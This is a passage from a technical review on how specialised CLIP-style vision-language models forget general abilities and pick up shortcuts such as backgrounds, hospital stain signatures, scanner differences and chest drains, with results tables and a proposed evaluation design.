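| random guessing | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 68.3% | 68.2% | 64.6% | 88.9% | 64.0% | 23.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 67.0% | 71.4% | 83.6% | 89.2% | 69.2% | 20.4% |
| BioCLIP | 18.6% | 17.9% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 44.7% |
| ArborCLIP | 11.3% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 42.2% |

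BioCLIP scores about twice as high as the general-purpose models on plants and fungi, but roughly 50 points lower on ImageNet, and it can no longer name car models at all. (Another table in the paper gives ArborCLIP lower scores on some of the plant sets, so its gain there is less certain.)

The losses are probably uneven across ImageNet's classes. About 400 of the 1,000 classes are animals, so a model that recognised 47% of the animals and nothing else would score about 18.6%. Wu and colleagues do not break the score down, but *BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports results on AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 common animals. BioCLIP scored 65.9 there, a larger general-purpose CLIP model scored 61.6, and the BioCLIP 2 model, which started from a general-purpose CLIP checkpoint, scored 69.5. A model trained on wildlife can evidently still classify some everyday photographs.

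Results on pet breeds show how much a zero-shot score depends on names. BioCLIP scores 3.9% on a dataset of 25 dog breeds and 12 cat breeds. A model that always distinguished cats from dogs but guessed the breed would score about 5.4%. BioCLIP was trained on millions of animals, so it can probably distinguish a cat from a dog. More likely, its text encoder no longer places breed names such as "Ragdoll" near the right pictures, since BioCLIP learned species names and all dog breeds belong to one species. PLIP's prompts had a similar problem with breast cancer.

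### How much forgetting to expect

Including general training data prevents much of the loss in performance on general images. Wu and colleagues trained their model, DALIP, on 10 million plant image-text pairs and as many as 4 million general ones.

| General pairs added | ImageNet | Plants and fungi |
|---|---|---|
| none | 18.6% | 52.0% |
| 1 million | 43.1% | 51.9% |
| 2 million | 47.8% | 51.6% |
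| 3 million | 49.2% | 51.3% |
| 4 million | 49.3% | 48.1% |

The first million pairs brought back about 25 points on ImageNet and cost almost nothing on plants. The fourth million added almost nothing on ImageNet and cost 3 points on plants. Even the best mixture left the model about 18 points below OpenCLIP, whose weights it started from. (The starting value of 18.6% is identical to BioCLIP's score, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

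DALIP also changes the training method. Besides the usual image and text vectors, it compares statistics of how the features within an image or caption vary together. Ordinary contrastive training on the same mixture with 3 million general pairs reached 46.8% on ImageNet, so this change contributes little to the recovery.

To choose the mixture, Wu and colleagues ran smaller experiments with 1 million plant pairs and fitted a curve to ImageNet accuracy, where $r$ is the general share of the data:

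$$
P(r)=49.74-19.65\,e^{-9.46\,r}
$$

On this curve, about 7% general data gives half of the possible gain. They chose 23%, which corresponds to the 3 million pairs above.

Other studies found both much smaller and much larger losses. In *CLIP-FMoE* (2026), plain fine-tuning lowered CLIP's average accuracy over 11 benchmarks by nearly 4%. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) studied how to make CLIP forget chosen images. Its plain fine-tuning baseline raised accuracy on the CIFAR classes the model was supposed to keep from 70.4% to 92.6%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 59.8% to 0.3%. Forgetting was the aim of that study, so its figures are a poor guide to ordinary specialisation, but they show how completely a model can lose general abilities while improving on a narrow task. *Don't Stop Learning* (2022) had already reported that fine-tuning damages CLIP's zero-shot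 classification and image-text matching.

We therefore can't assume that PLIP or FashionCLIP lost as much performance on general images as BioCLIP did. FashionCLIP trained for only about ten hours and improved even on tiny greyscale pictures of clothes that look nothing like its catalogue images, so it may have lost much less. RemoteCLIP's ViT-B/32 lost 11 points on EuroSAT's satellite images, so further training can make a model worse even on images close to its own domain.

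### Training without drawings

A complementary approach is to leave a kind of image out of training. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) does this with renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and other graphics. CLIP recognises objects in renditions unusually well, and the paper tests whether it learned to do so from photographs or from the many renditions on the web.

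They started with the 200 million image-text pairs that remain in LAION-400M after near-duplicates are removed. They labelled 19,000 of the images by hand, trained classifiers on most of these labels, and set the thresholds for 98% precision. This produced sets of 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets in the same way and trained ViT-B/32 models from scratch.

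| Training set (57 million pairs) | Accuracy, photographs | Accuracy, renditions |
|---|---|---|
| photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| random LAION sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on them as models trained on the random sample. On most of the rendition test sets, the ratio of the two accuracies was about 0.4, and it barely changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million pairs. More photographs alone would therefore probably not have closed the gap, although models trained on more photographs needed fewer added renditions to reach the same accuracy. A balanced mixture gave the best overall results, but the best ratio of renditions to photographs is given as 1:3 to 1:1 in the paper's text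 and as 1:1 to 3:1 in a figure caption.

An earlier study by the same group, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), removed only training images that closely resembled the test images. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, then fell by just 11% in relative terms. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the pruned training set, over 11 million images, were still renditions. Whether a model has trained on that kind of image at all apparently matters more than whether it has seen near-copies of the test images.

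These results apply most directly to specialised models that were not initialised from a general-purpose model, such as CONCH. Such models are unlikely to learn to recognise polar bears from pathology slides. PLIP, FashionCLIP and RemoteCLIP started from the weights of a model trained on ordinary photographs, so for them the question is how much of that earlier learning remains. The experiment also varied the images' style but not their backgrounds, so it measures lost recognition but not reliance on context.

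### When a style suggests the wrong classes

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) examined a question closer to shortcut learning. They combined a set of captioned photographs with DomainNet, which shows 345 classes in six styles, including photographs, clip art, sketches and quick doodles. They set aside 15 classes, such as penguin, pizza and traffic light, and tested whether a model could recognise them in a style in which it had never seen them. The model always chose among all 345 classes. For each test style, the training sets were similar in size.

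| Training data | Clip art | Sketches | Doodles |
|---|---|---|---|
| photographs only | 20.3% | 19.5% | 0.8% |
| photographs and all styles except the test style | 27.4% | 30.1% | 4.8% |
| photographs and the test style, without the 15 classes | 17.1% | 19.2% | 2.0% |
| all styles, without the 15 classes in the test style | 27.6% | 28.1% | 1.7% |
| all styles, with the 15 classes in the test style | 36.6% | 44.3% | 51.5% |

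Other styles helped with clip art and sketches, but closed less than half the gap between photographs only and the last row. More surprisingly, sketches of the other 330 classes did not help the model recognise sketches of the 15. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned the shortcut that any sketch shows one of the 330 classes, which is true in training but false for every sketch in the test.

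To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the training sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on the 15 classes rose from 19.2% to 27.1% when the other styles were absent, and from 28.1% to 36.9% when they were present. The replacement sketches came from a different dataset, so other differences may have contributed. But when the researchers kept the new sketches and gradually removed classes that competed as answers, accuracy rose fairly steadily, which supports the shortcut explanation.

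Doodles are an extreme case. With all styles in training, the model recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% from the 15 classes it had not. Kempf and colleagues suspected that captions containing words like "doodle" taught the model to treat doodles as a separate group. Training with captions that lacked these words brought the image vectors of doodles closer to those of other styles, but accuracy on the 15 classes was still only 0.7%. Inside the image encoder, the components that processed doodles overlapped less with those for other styles than the other styles' components overlapped with each other. Similar final vectors therefore do not guarantee that a model recognises an object the same way in every style.

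Broader training data partly reduced the problem. With photographs from CC12M, a web collection that also contains many sketches and clip art, adding sketches of the 330 classes lowered accuracy on the 15 from 48.3% to 41.7% when no other style was present. When the other styles were present, accuracy stayed at about 51%. A general-purpose parent model is trained on even more varied data, so the effect may be weaker in a specialised model than in these experiments, at least before forgetting begins.

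### Three hypotheses about background cues

Further training on a narrow domain could stop a model from relying on a background cue it inherited from the general model. It could also replace that cue with a domain prior, which is a tendency to favour the domain's classes whenever a picture looks like the domain. A fashion model, for instance, might favour the names of clothes when it sees a white backdrop. Or the training could weaken object recognition, so that the model relies more on context.

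The bear example can show how these hypotheses differ. The invented numbers below are margins, meaning the scaled similarity for "polar bear" minus that for the highest-scoring wrong answer. A positive total means the model is right. The parent model has a stronger animal signal here than in the earlier example.

| Model | Contribution of animal | Contribution of snow / grass / white backdrop | Total on snow | Total on grass | Total on white |
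|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| parent | +4 | +3 / −3 / 0 | +7 | +1 | +4 |
| child, cue removed | +4 | +1 / −1 / 0 | +5 | +3 | +4 |
| child, domain prior | +4 | +1 / −1 / −6 | +5 | +3 | −2 |
| child, weaker recognition | +2 | +3 / −3 / 0 | +5 | −1 | +2 |

All three child models have the same margin on snow, so a test on usual backgrounds can't distinguish them. Testing on grass identifies the model with weaker recognition, and testing on a white backdrop identifies the one with the domain prior. A real model may combine all three changes.

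There is no evidence yet that specialisation removes a background cue. FashionCLIP's training on white backdrops did not teach it to ignore snow or grass, so any existing association between an object and such a background would weaken only as a side effect of other changes to the weights. BioCLIP's 2.7% accuracy on scenes does not show that these associations have weakened, because that test measures how well the model matches pictures of places with the names of places. The model could still place the prompt "polar bear" close to snowy images even if it no longer associated the word "snow" with them. BioCLIP's training may also have strengthened some of these associations, since wildlife photographs show animals in their habitats.

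The sketch experiments are the best evidence for a domain prior. The ColoredCOCO experiment also supports the idea that further training can create a new cue. In both cases, however, the style or colour varied between training images, so it helped match images to captions, whereas FashionCLIP's white backdrop could not help because it was uniform.

Mixing general images into the training data could preserve general accuracy and still create a domain prior. If a developer adds ordinary web photographs to a fashion catalogue to prevent forgetting, a white backdrop now distinguishes catalogue images from most of the others, so the model can lower its loss by linking white backdrops with the names of clothes. Wu and colleagues' accuracy figures can't show whether mixed training had this effect on their plant model.

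Measurements show that BioCLIP clearly lost much of its ability to name everyday things, as the weaker-recognition hypothesis requires. The hypothesis also requires the background links to survive better than the object links, which nobody has tested. *Concept Regions Matter* provides an analogy from a general-purpose model, OpenAI's ViT-B/16, using COVAR. Making the object smaller raised the background-driven share of errors from 15.6% to 33.9%, while the share of confusions between similar classes fell from 43.7% to 23.7%. This is what the hypothesis predicts, although the error-classification method probably exaggerates the change for small objects.

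Turning the pictures upside down gave a different result. The same model's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 35.2%, but the share of errors driven by the background fell slightly, to 14.2%. Making objects harder to recognise therefore does not always shift errors towards the background. However, the background was upside down too, which may have made it less useful to the model. A specialised model that has forgotten an object might behave as this model did in either case, or differently from both.

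### Why raw drops mislead

Suppose a general-purpose model's accuracy falls from 85% on usual backgrounds to 70% on unusual ones, while the accuracy of a specialised model derived from it falls from 20% to 12%. The general-purpose model loses more percentage points (15 versus 8), but the specialised model loses a larger share of its accuracy (40% versus about 18%), so which model appears to depend more on the background changes with the measure.

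| Measure | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| points lost | 15 | 8 |
| share of accuracy lost | 18% | 40% |
| increase in errors | 100% (from 15% to 30%) | 10% (from 80% to 88%) |
| share of above-chance accuracy lost, 10 classes | 20% | 80% |

Specialisation seems to have made the model more robust when measured by points of accuracy lost or the increase in errors, but less robust when measured by the share of accuracy lost. The specialised model can't lose more than 20 points or add more than 20 points of errors, so the two measures that favour it partly reflect its low starting accuracy. For the same reason, a checkpoint trained on 1.4 million pairs had almost no drop on CounterAnimal.

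The number of classes also matters. With 10 classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the child model is only 2 points above chance on unusual backgrounds and has lost four fifths of its accuracy above chance. With 1,000 classes, guessing gives 0.1%, so correcting for chance hardly changes the result.

A relative measure does not solve the problem either, because the two models may classify different animals correctly. If the child model still recognises only a few species with very typical habitats, the parent model might also lose 40% of its accuracy on those species. The difference between the models would then come from which species each one recognises rather than how it uses backgrounds.

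### A fair test of parent and child

The models needed for a fair test already exist. PLIP, the first FashionCLIP and one version of RemoteCLIP were all built from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and have the same encoder architecture, so that model could serve as the baseline for all three. Comparing BioCLIP 2 with the model it was built from would be a useful fourth comparison, because BioCLIP 2 still recognises everyday animals.

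1. Cut out objects from photographs that neither model was trained on, and place every object on the same set of backgrounds. The set should include a usual scene, an unusual one, plain grey, and one typical of the specialised domain, such as a white studio backdrop.
2. Paste each object back onto its original background as a control for damage from the editing.
3. Use a separate set of photographs to find classes that both models recognise well above chance on grey. Choosing the classes from the test results themselves would favour whichever model happened to do well, a problem that also affects CounterAnimal.
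4. Give both models the same prompts and the same list of possible answers. Include some names from the specialised domain, because a domain prior can't show up if "coat" is not an option.
5. Report accuracy for every class and background, together with the chance level.

The grey background matters because accuracy can differ between groups of photographs even when the scenery is gone, as *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* found on CounterAnimal. Using the same object on every background removes most of these differences. The Waterbirds test that Ranasinghe and colleagues ran on OpenAI's CLIP already does this, though it still has the problem with its class names.

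Margins would provide information that accuracy doesn't. For each object, a researcher can divide the change in margin between the usual and unusual backgrounds by the margin on grey. In the invented example, this ratio is 1.5 (6/4) for the parent, 0.5 for the child that lost the cue and 3 for the child with weaker recognition. Dividing cancels any difference in logit scale between the models. The ratio becomes unstable when the margin on grey is close to zero, which is another reason to use only classes that both models recognise.

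The prompt results need a separate check, because a specialised model may still represent an object in its image vectors but no longer match it to the right name. Training a linear classifier on each model's frozen image vectors, using objects on grey backgrounds, avoids the text encoder. If the specialised model depends heavily on backgrounds when tested with prompts but not with this classifier, the problem probably lies in how it matches images to words. The same test could also be used to score repaired models, such as those made by averaging the weights of the specialised model and the general model it was trained from.

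The test needs a fairly large number of objects. With 1,000 objects and accuracies near 75%, the margin of error on the difference between the parent's drop and the child's is about 5 points if all the errors are independent, and usually less when both models classify the same objects. Suitable classes should be easy to find for FashionCLIP, which ought to recognise shoes and bags, and perhaps for RemoteCLIP, which was trained on ships and cars seen from above. PLIP may not recognise any everyday objects well enough, in which case the test could show that it has forgotten them but not how it uses their backgrounds.

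## Shortcuts inside the specialised domains

Every hospital cuts, stains and scans tissue in its own way, and an image encoder can pick up the differences. If most of the cancer slides in a training set come from one hospital, a model can use the shade of that hospital's stain to predict cancer, much as it can use snow or grass to identify an animal in a photograph. Chest X-rays contain similar cues, including tubes, wires and the markings of different scanners.

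A cue is *decodable* if a simple classifier can detect it from a model's image vectors. It *changes the prediction* if the prediction would have been different without it. A decodable cue doesn't necessarily change the prediction, because a classifier may not use all the information in the vectors.

### How to measure a hospital's signature

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten pathology encoders. They took 2,000 patches (small squares cut from slides) covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar vectors, and divided the number showing the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. They called this ratio the *robustness index*. In their dataset, vectors arranged at random would give a ratio of 1. Only one of the ten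 models, Virchow2, scored higher, at 1.2.

Many of a patch's neighbours share both its tissue type and its hospital, so they cannot show which of the two brought them close. A newer version of the index leaves them out. It belongs to PathoROB, a benchmark that BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, and its partners published in June 2026. For a tumour patch from hospital A, the new index counts only tumour patches from other hospitals and normal patches from A:

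$$
\text{RI}=\frac{\text{same tissue, other hospital}}{\text{same tissue, other hospital}+\text{other tissue, same hospital}}
$$

The counts include the neighbours of all patches. If there are three neighbours of the first kind for every one of the second, the index is 0.75. This version ranges from 0 to 1, so its values are not comparable with those of the older ratio.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that many patches have no informative neighbour at all. On Camelyon, a set of 20,400 lymph-node patches from two hospitals, the index rests on only 10% to 46% of the patches, depending on the model. They propose a margin that every patch receives. Let $d_S$ be the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same tissue from the other hospital, and $d_H$ the average distance to the five nearest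 with the other tissue from the same hospital. The margin is

$$
\frac{d_H-d_S}{d_H+d_S}
$$

The margin is positive when tissue matters more than hospital for that patch, and negative when hospital matters more. At a margin of 0.20, the misleading patches are 1.5 times as far away as the helpful ones.

### PLIP, CONCH and a model of ordinary photographs

Grisi and colleagues tested 20 pathology encoders on Camelyon, along with DINOv2-B, which learned from ordinary photographs without captions. The table shows six of the pathology encoders and DINOv2-B. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, both for the hospital and for the tissue (tumour or normal).

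| Model | Training | Hospital identified | Tissue identified | Robustness index | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | slides and captions | 95.4% | 97.1% | 0.662 | 0.20 |
| CONCHv1.5 | UNI, then slides and captions | 91.3% | 97.1% | 0.774 | 0.19 |
| MUSK | slides, then slides and captions | 98.3% | 95.8% | 0.366 | 0.04 |
| Virchow2 | slides only | 95.7% | 98.8% | 0.806 | 0.20 |
| UNI | slides only | 99.9% | 98.2% | 0.108 | −0.03 |
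| Hibou-L | slides only | 100.0% | 97.1% | 0.013 | −0.44 |
| DINOv2-B | ordinary photographs | 91.2% | 91.9% | 0.561 | 0.05 |

The hospital can be decoded from every model, including the one that never trained on pathology, unsurprisingly, since one hospital's slides are visibly more purple than the other's. Specialisation can shift the balance between hospital and tissue information in either direction. Eight of the 20 pathology models had a higher median margin than DINOv2-B, one had the same and 11 had a lower one. For those 11, training on slides apparently strengthened the hospital's signature more than the signs of disease. DINOv2-B is not a CLIP-style model, though, so this comparison can't replace the missing one with OpenAI's CLIP.

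UNI and CONCHv1.5 come closest to a before-and-after test of training on captions. CONCHv1.5's image encoder started from UNI and was then trained on 1.26 million image-caption pairs. The robustness index rose from 0.108 to 0.774, and a classifier's accuracy at identifying the hospital fell from 99.9% to 91.3%, while accuracy at recognising tissue fell by about one point. The index covers different shares of the patches for the two models, but the margin covers all of them and also improved. Training on captions about tissue may do little to make a model encode the stain. The new images and the shorter output vector could also have contributed.

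Training on captions does not guarantee this result. MUSK also learned from captions, and its index is below that of DINOv2-B. In *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025) used a different test to compare eight pathology models on 621 slides of skin tumours from hospitals in Valencia and Granada. They averaged the patch vectors of each slide, projected the averages onto a plane and measured how tightly the slides clustered by hospital. A score of 0 means the two groups overlap, and 1 means they are far apart. PLIP, which learned from pathologists' tweets, had the worst score, 0.686. KEEP, another model trained with captions, had the best, 0.028.

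On the older robustness index, PLIP scored 0.579 and CONCH 0.804, which supports ranking CONCH as the more robust model. The dataset has six tumour types and only two hospitals, so a random arrangement would score about 0.4. Scores below 1 therefore do not show that the hospital outweighs the tumour type in either model.

PLIP's result may arise because a pathologist on Twitter tends to photograph slides with the same microscope and write in the same style. The model could then lower its contrastive loss by matching the look of the pictures to the style of the text, much as a radiology model could use markers and phrasing in the analysis by Gao and colleagues. Nobody has tested this explanation. PLIP may also have inherited its sensitivity to colour from OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which Meseguer and colleagues did not include in their study. Their two hospitals used scanners from different manufacturers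 and saw different mixes of tumours, so the clusters cannot be attributed to the stain alone.

PLIP was also the least accurate of the eight models at naming the tumour type. It scored 67.5%, more than ten points below the next-lowest model. Meseguer and colleagues found that models with stronger hospital clustering tended to be less accurate. This is weak evidence that the hospital cue caused the errors, because there were only eight models and PLIP also does poorly on other pathology tasks.

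### When hospital and diagnosis coincide

de Jong and colleagues looked for the hospital's influence in individual errors. They classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours and then examined the neighbours that had voted for the wrong cancer type. If the hospital played no part, one in five of these would come from the same centre as the patch. All ten models exceeded that share, and for one of them, Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest wrong neighbours came from the same centre. For this simple classifier, the hospital cue clearly affected the answers. BIFOLD describes a similar case, in which a model confidently called a malignant patch normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

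A stronger test changes the training data and keeps the test data fixed. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the vectors of six frozen encoders and varied the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each diagnosis comes from only one hospital. If both hospitals and both diagnoses are equally represented, a V of 0.5 means that one hospital supplies 75% of the malignant slides and the other supplies 75% of the benign ones. The test slides always had a V of 0, so a classifier that relied only on the hospital would be right half the time.

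Accuracy generally fell as V rose. Because the encoders and test slides stayed the same, the hospital must have changed some predictions. Carretero and colleagues summarised each model by the area under its accuracy curve as V goes from 0 to 1. The table gives this area, as a percentage, for classifiers that learn how much attention to give each patch.

| Encoder | Captions in training | Skin | Lymph node | Breast | Lung |
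|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | yes | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 |
| KEEP | yes | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| Virchow2 | no | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 |
| UNI2 | no | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| H-Optimus-1 | no | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| KAIKO | no | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 |

The two models trained with captions did far better than the others on breast and lung cancer but had no consistent advantage on skin. KEEP scored lowest on lymph nodes even though its vectors showed little clustering by hospital, so encoding little information about the hospital does not ensure a good score.

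The area is hard to interpret partly because it combines accuracy with robustness. A classifier that scores 65% at every level of V gets an area of 65, and so does one that falls steadily from 85% to 45% as V rises. KEEP's 54.8 could reflect a sharp drop in accuracy at high V or a general failure to find small tumours in lymph nodes. The breast cancer results are less ambiguous, because Carretero and colleagues report that CONCH and KEEP maintained their performance even when hospital and diagnosis were strongly linked.

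Grisi and colleagues avoided the mixture by dividing each loss by the classifier's above-chance accuracy at a V of 0. Encoders with larger margins lost less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets. The association was weaker (0.64 to 0.85) on patches from hospitals absent from the training data, where unfamiliar slides also cause errors. The geometry of the vectors therefore predicts fairly well how much a skewed training set will harm a classifier's accuracy. However, only three of the 20 encoders had learned from captions, and none of these tests used zero-shot prompts. In zero-shot use, a user gives CONCH a written description of each cancer and trains no classifier, so the hospital can affect the answer only through links that the model learned in pretraining.

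The signature also seems at least partly separable from the tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training raised the mean robustness index of every encoder tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366, with only small changes in how often neighbouring patches shared a tissue class. But when Carretero and colleagues tried a cruder correction, removing each hospital's typical offset and spread from the vectors, it lowered the area under the curve in 34 of 48 settings.

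### The same tissue under different stains and scanners

Hospitals also differ in their patients, so some researchers have varied the stain or scanner directly. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset from several scanners and found that large pathology models still showed scanner bias.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports more favourable results from controlled staining and scanning experiments on soft tissue tumours with seven AI models. Three of the models, UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, showed "encouraging robustness", particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

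TITAN did less well in the test by Grisi and colleagues. When they linked hospital and diagnosis in a training set of prostate biopsies, a classifier built on TITAN lost on average 18.9% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 7.8% for one built on PRISM, another whole-slide model. The two results are compatible, because the first experiment tested whether an unfamiliar stain confuses a classifier, and the second tested whether a classifier uses a familiar stain that happens to predict the label.

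### Chest drains

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on an X-ray. A model that relies on the tube to detect pneumothorax will recognise patients already under treatment and may miss those who still need a diagnosis.

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six CLIP-style models for this problem in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. They used zero-shot classification on test images from NIH-CXR14, a public collection, with one prompt for the disease and one for "No Findings". Five of the six models did better on images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted precision-recall score where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The abstract includes all six models in this finding, but the results section excludes CXR-CLIP. CXR-CLIP was barely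 better than guessing on another collection, with an average AUC of 0.54 over six conditions (0.5 is guessing), so its lack of a gap isn't evidence of robustness.

How strongly this suggests a shortcut depends on the accuracy of the drain labels. Human annotators had marked drains only in images with a pneumothorax, so Sourget and colleagues trained a detector to label the rest. According to counts in a later paper that uses the same labels, the detector found drains in 10,494 of the 22,931 test images without a pneumothorax (46%), which seems high for an invasive treatment. If many of those labels are wrong, the "drain" group mixes pneumothorax patients who have drains with other patients who don't, and a model can score well just by detecting the drain. If the labels are right, every image in the group shows a drain, so the drain alone can't distinguish patients with a pneumothorax from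 those without one. The better score would then need another explanation, such as larger and more visible lung collapses among treated patients. Comparing untreated pneumothorax with drained lungs that have no pneumothorax would be a more decisive test.

In the same study, small neural networks could predict a patient's sex from the image vectors with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.97, depending on the model, and race with an AUC between 0.67 and 0.80. Yet diagnostic performance differed less between sexes and between races than between age groups. Sourget and colleagues say that encoding an attribute does not show that a model uses it as a shortcut.

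They did not test a general-purpose CLIP on X-rays, but they cite earlier work on glaucoma, an eye disease, in which performance differed between patient groups, especially for models trained on natural images. So medical training does not always make such gaps worse, though a gap between patient groups does not necessarily come from a visual shortcut.

Other kinds of model can also use treatment devices as shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that "wiring", such as pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, was among the main concepts a large multimodal model used to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones.

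### Drains and scanners across MedCLIP's layers

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, examined the inner layers of MedCLIP, one of the six models. MedCLIP aligns images and texts according to their medical content, so it can also learn from unpaired data. They froze its image encoder, a ResNet-50, and attached 17 linear classifiers at successive depths. They trained these classifiers on labelled X-rays, so the results show what information a new classifier uses from the encoder, not how MedCLIP responds to a prompt.

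For pneumothorax on NIH-CXR14, the final classifier reached an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. The gap is small, and the doubts about the drain labels apply here too. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found drains in three that were labelled as having none.

The layer-by-layer results are suggestive at most. The classifiers' confidence stayed low through the first blocks of the network and rose from the thirteenth. In images without a pneumothorax, final confidence was higher when a drain was present. Earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts had found that small, local cues took effect in late layers and diffuse noise in early ones, so the late rise is consistent with a small, local cue such as a drain. But Pedersen and colleagues define confidence as distance from a probability of 0.5 in either direction, so the curves can't show whether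 a drain moved the answer towards pneumothorax or away from it.

The published PadChest results contain stronger evidence of a scanner shortcut. PadChest is a Spanish collection of X-rays taken on scanners from two manufacturers. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

| Condition | Positive training images, Philips / Imaging Dynamics | AUC, Philips only | AUC, Imaging Dynamics only | AUC, all images |
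|---|---|---|---|---|
| enlarged heart | 3,190 / 3,034 | 0.893 | 0.917 | 0.905 |
| pneumothorax | 219 / 29 | 0.801 | 0.852 | 0.875 |

For an enlarged heart, the overall AUC lies between the values for the two scanners. For pneumothorax it is higher than both, which can happen only if the classifier does especially well at ranking a positive image above a negative one from the other scanner. Based on the number of test images in each group, its AUC on these mixed pairs works out at about 0.945. In nearly all of these pairs, the positive image is from a Philips scanner and the negative one is from an Imaging Dynamics scanner. The classifier therefore appears to give Philips images higher pneumothorax scores, as expected when 88% of the positive training images came from Philips and the negative ones were split evenly between the two scanners.

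The scanner seems to affect how the classifier ranks patients, which goes beyond decodability. The estimate is based on only 82 positive test images, four of them from Imaging Dynamics. The cue may be something other than image noise, since Imaging Dynamics X-rays have an "R" in the corner and the two machines may have served different kinds of patient. Pedersen and colleagues do not think their curves are enough to tell a diffuse cue from a local one.

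### Planted watermarks

The results for drains and scanners show that CLIP-style X-ray models can learn shortcuts, but not whether they are more or less vulnerable than ordinary supervised models. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, compared the two by adding their own shortcut. They assigned a symbol to each of five conditions and stamped symbols on 90% of the training X-rays. The symbols matched the patient's conditions on 90% of the stamped images and marked the conditions the patient did not have on the rest.

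Palepu and Beam trained one ResNet-50 on the labels and another contrastively on the radiology reports. They then trained both further on a small set of X-rays without watermarks. The table gives the average AUC over the five conditions. In the last column, the symbol appears only on patients without the condition, so a value near 0 means the model follows the symbol almost perfectly.

| Model trained with watermarks | No watermark in test | Matching watermark | Reversed watermark |
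|---|---|---|---|
| supervised | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| supervised, then clean training | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| image-text, zero-shot | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| image-text, then clean training | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

Only the symbol differs between the columns, so this experiment directly measures the symbol's effect on predictions. The supervised model relied on the symbol almost completely. The image-text model relied on it less, but its zero-shot AUC of 0.165 was still much worse than guessing. A version trained on the same reports with unmarked images scored 0.737 on the reversed watermarks.

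The two models differ most after the clean training, and Palepu and Beam conclude that image-text models "forget" shortcuts faster. However, their procedure favoured the image-text model. That model received a new classification layer before the clean training, while the supervised model kept the layer that had learned to use the symbols. Because the clean images had no symbols, training on them did not penalise this layer for using symbols. Giving the supervised model a new layer too would have made the comparison fairer.

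Even so, the direction of the result fits Xue and colleagues' theory. A report describes much more about a patient than five labels do, so the symbol accounts for less of the match between image and text. Palepu and Beam acknowledge that their watermarks were probably more closely tied to the labels than real markers are. The experiment supports the relative claim that contrastive training on reports reduces dependence on a planted cue, which is compatible with the dependence on drains that Sourget and colleagues suspect.

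### Region, sensor and season in aerial images

Aerial images vary with the place and the camera, much as medical images vary with the hospital. Roofs, soils and field shapes differ between regions, sensors differ in resolution and colour, and the same field may be green in June and brown in November. Any of these differences can become a shortcut if it coincides with a label or with particular wording in the captions.

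RemoteCLIP's training data makes shortcuts possible, because images from each source dataset share a look and their generated captions share a limited vocabulary. The model could associate the sharpness and angle of drone pictures with words for vehicles, and then undercount cars in satellite images. There is too little evidence to say whether RemoteCLIP learned this shortcut.

RemoteCLIP's loss of accuracy on EuroSAT can't be attributed to the sensor, because those images differ from most of the training data in content as well as resolution. Comparing images of the same places from two sensors, or in two seasons, would keep the content nearly constant. The robustness index would also work here, with the region or sensor in place of the hospital. It would measure how strongly a model encodes that cue, but a test with altered training data, like that of Carretero and colleagues, would still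 be needed to find out whether the cue changes predictions.

### From the studio to the street

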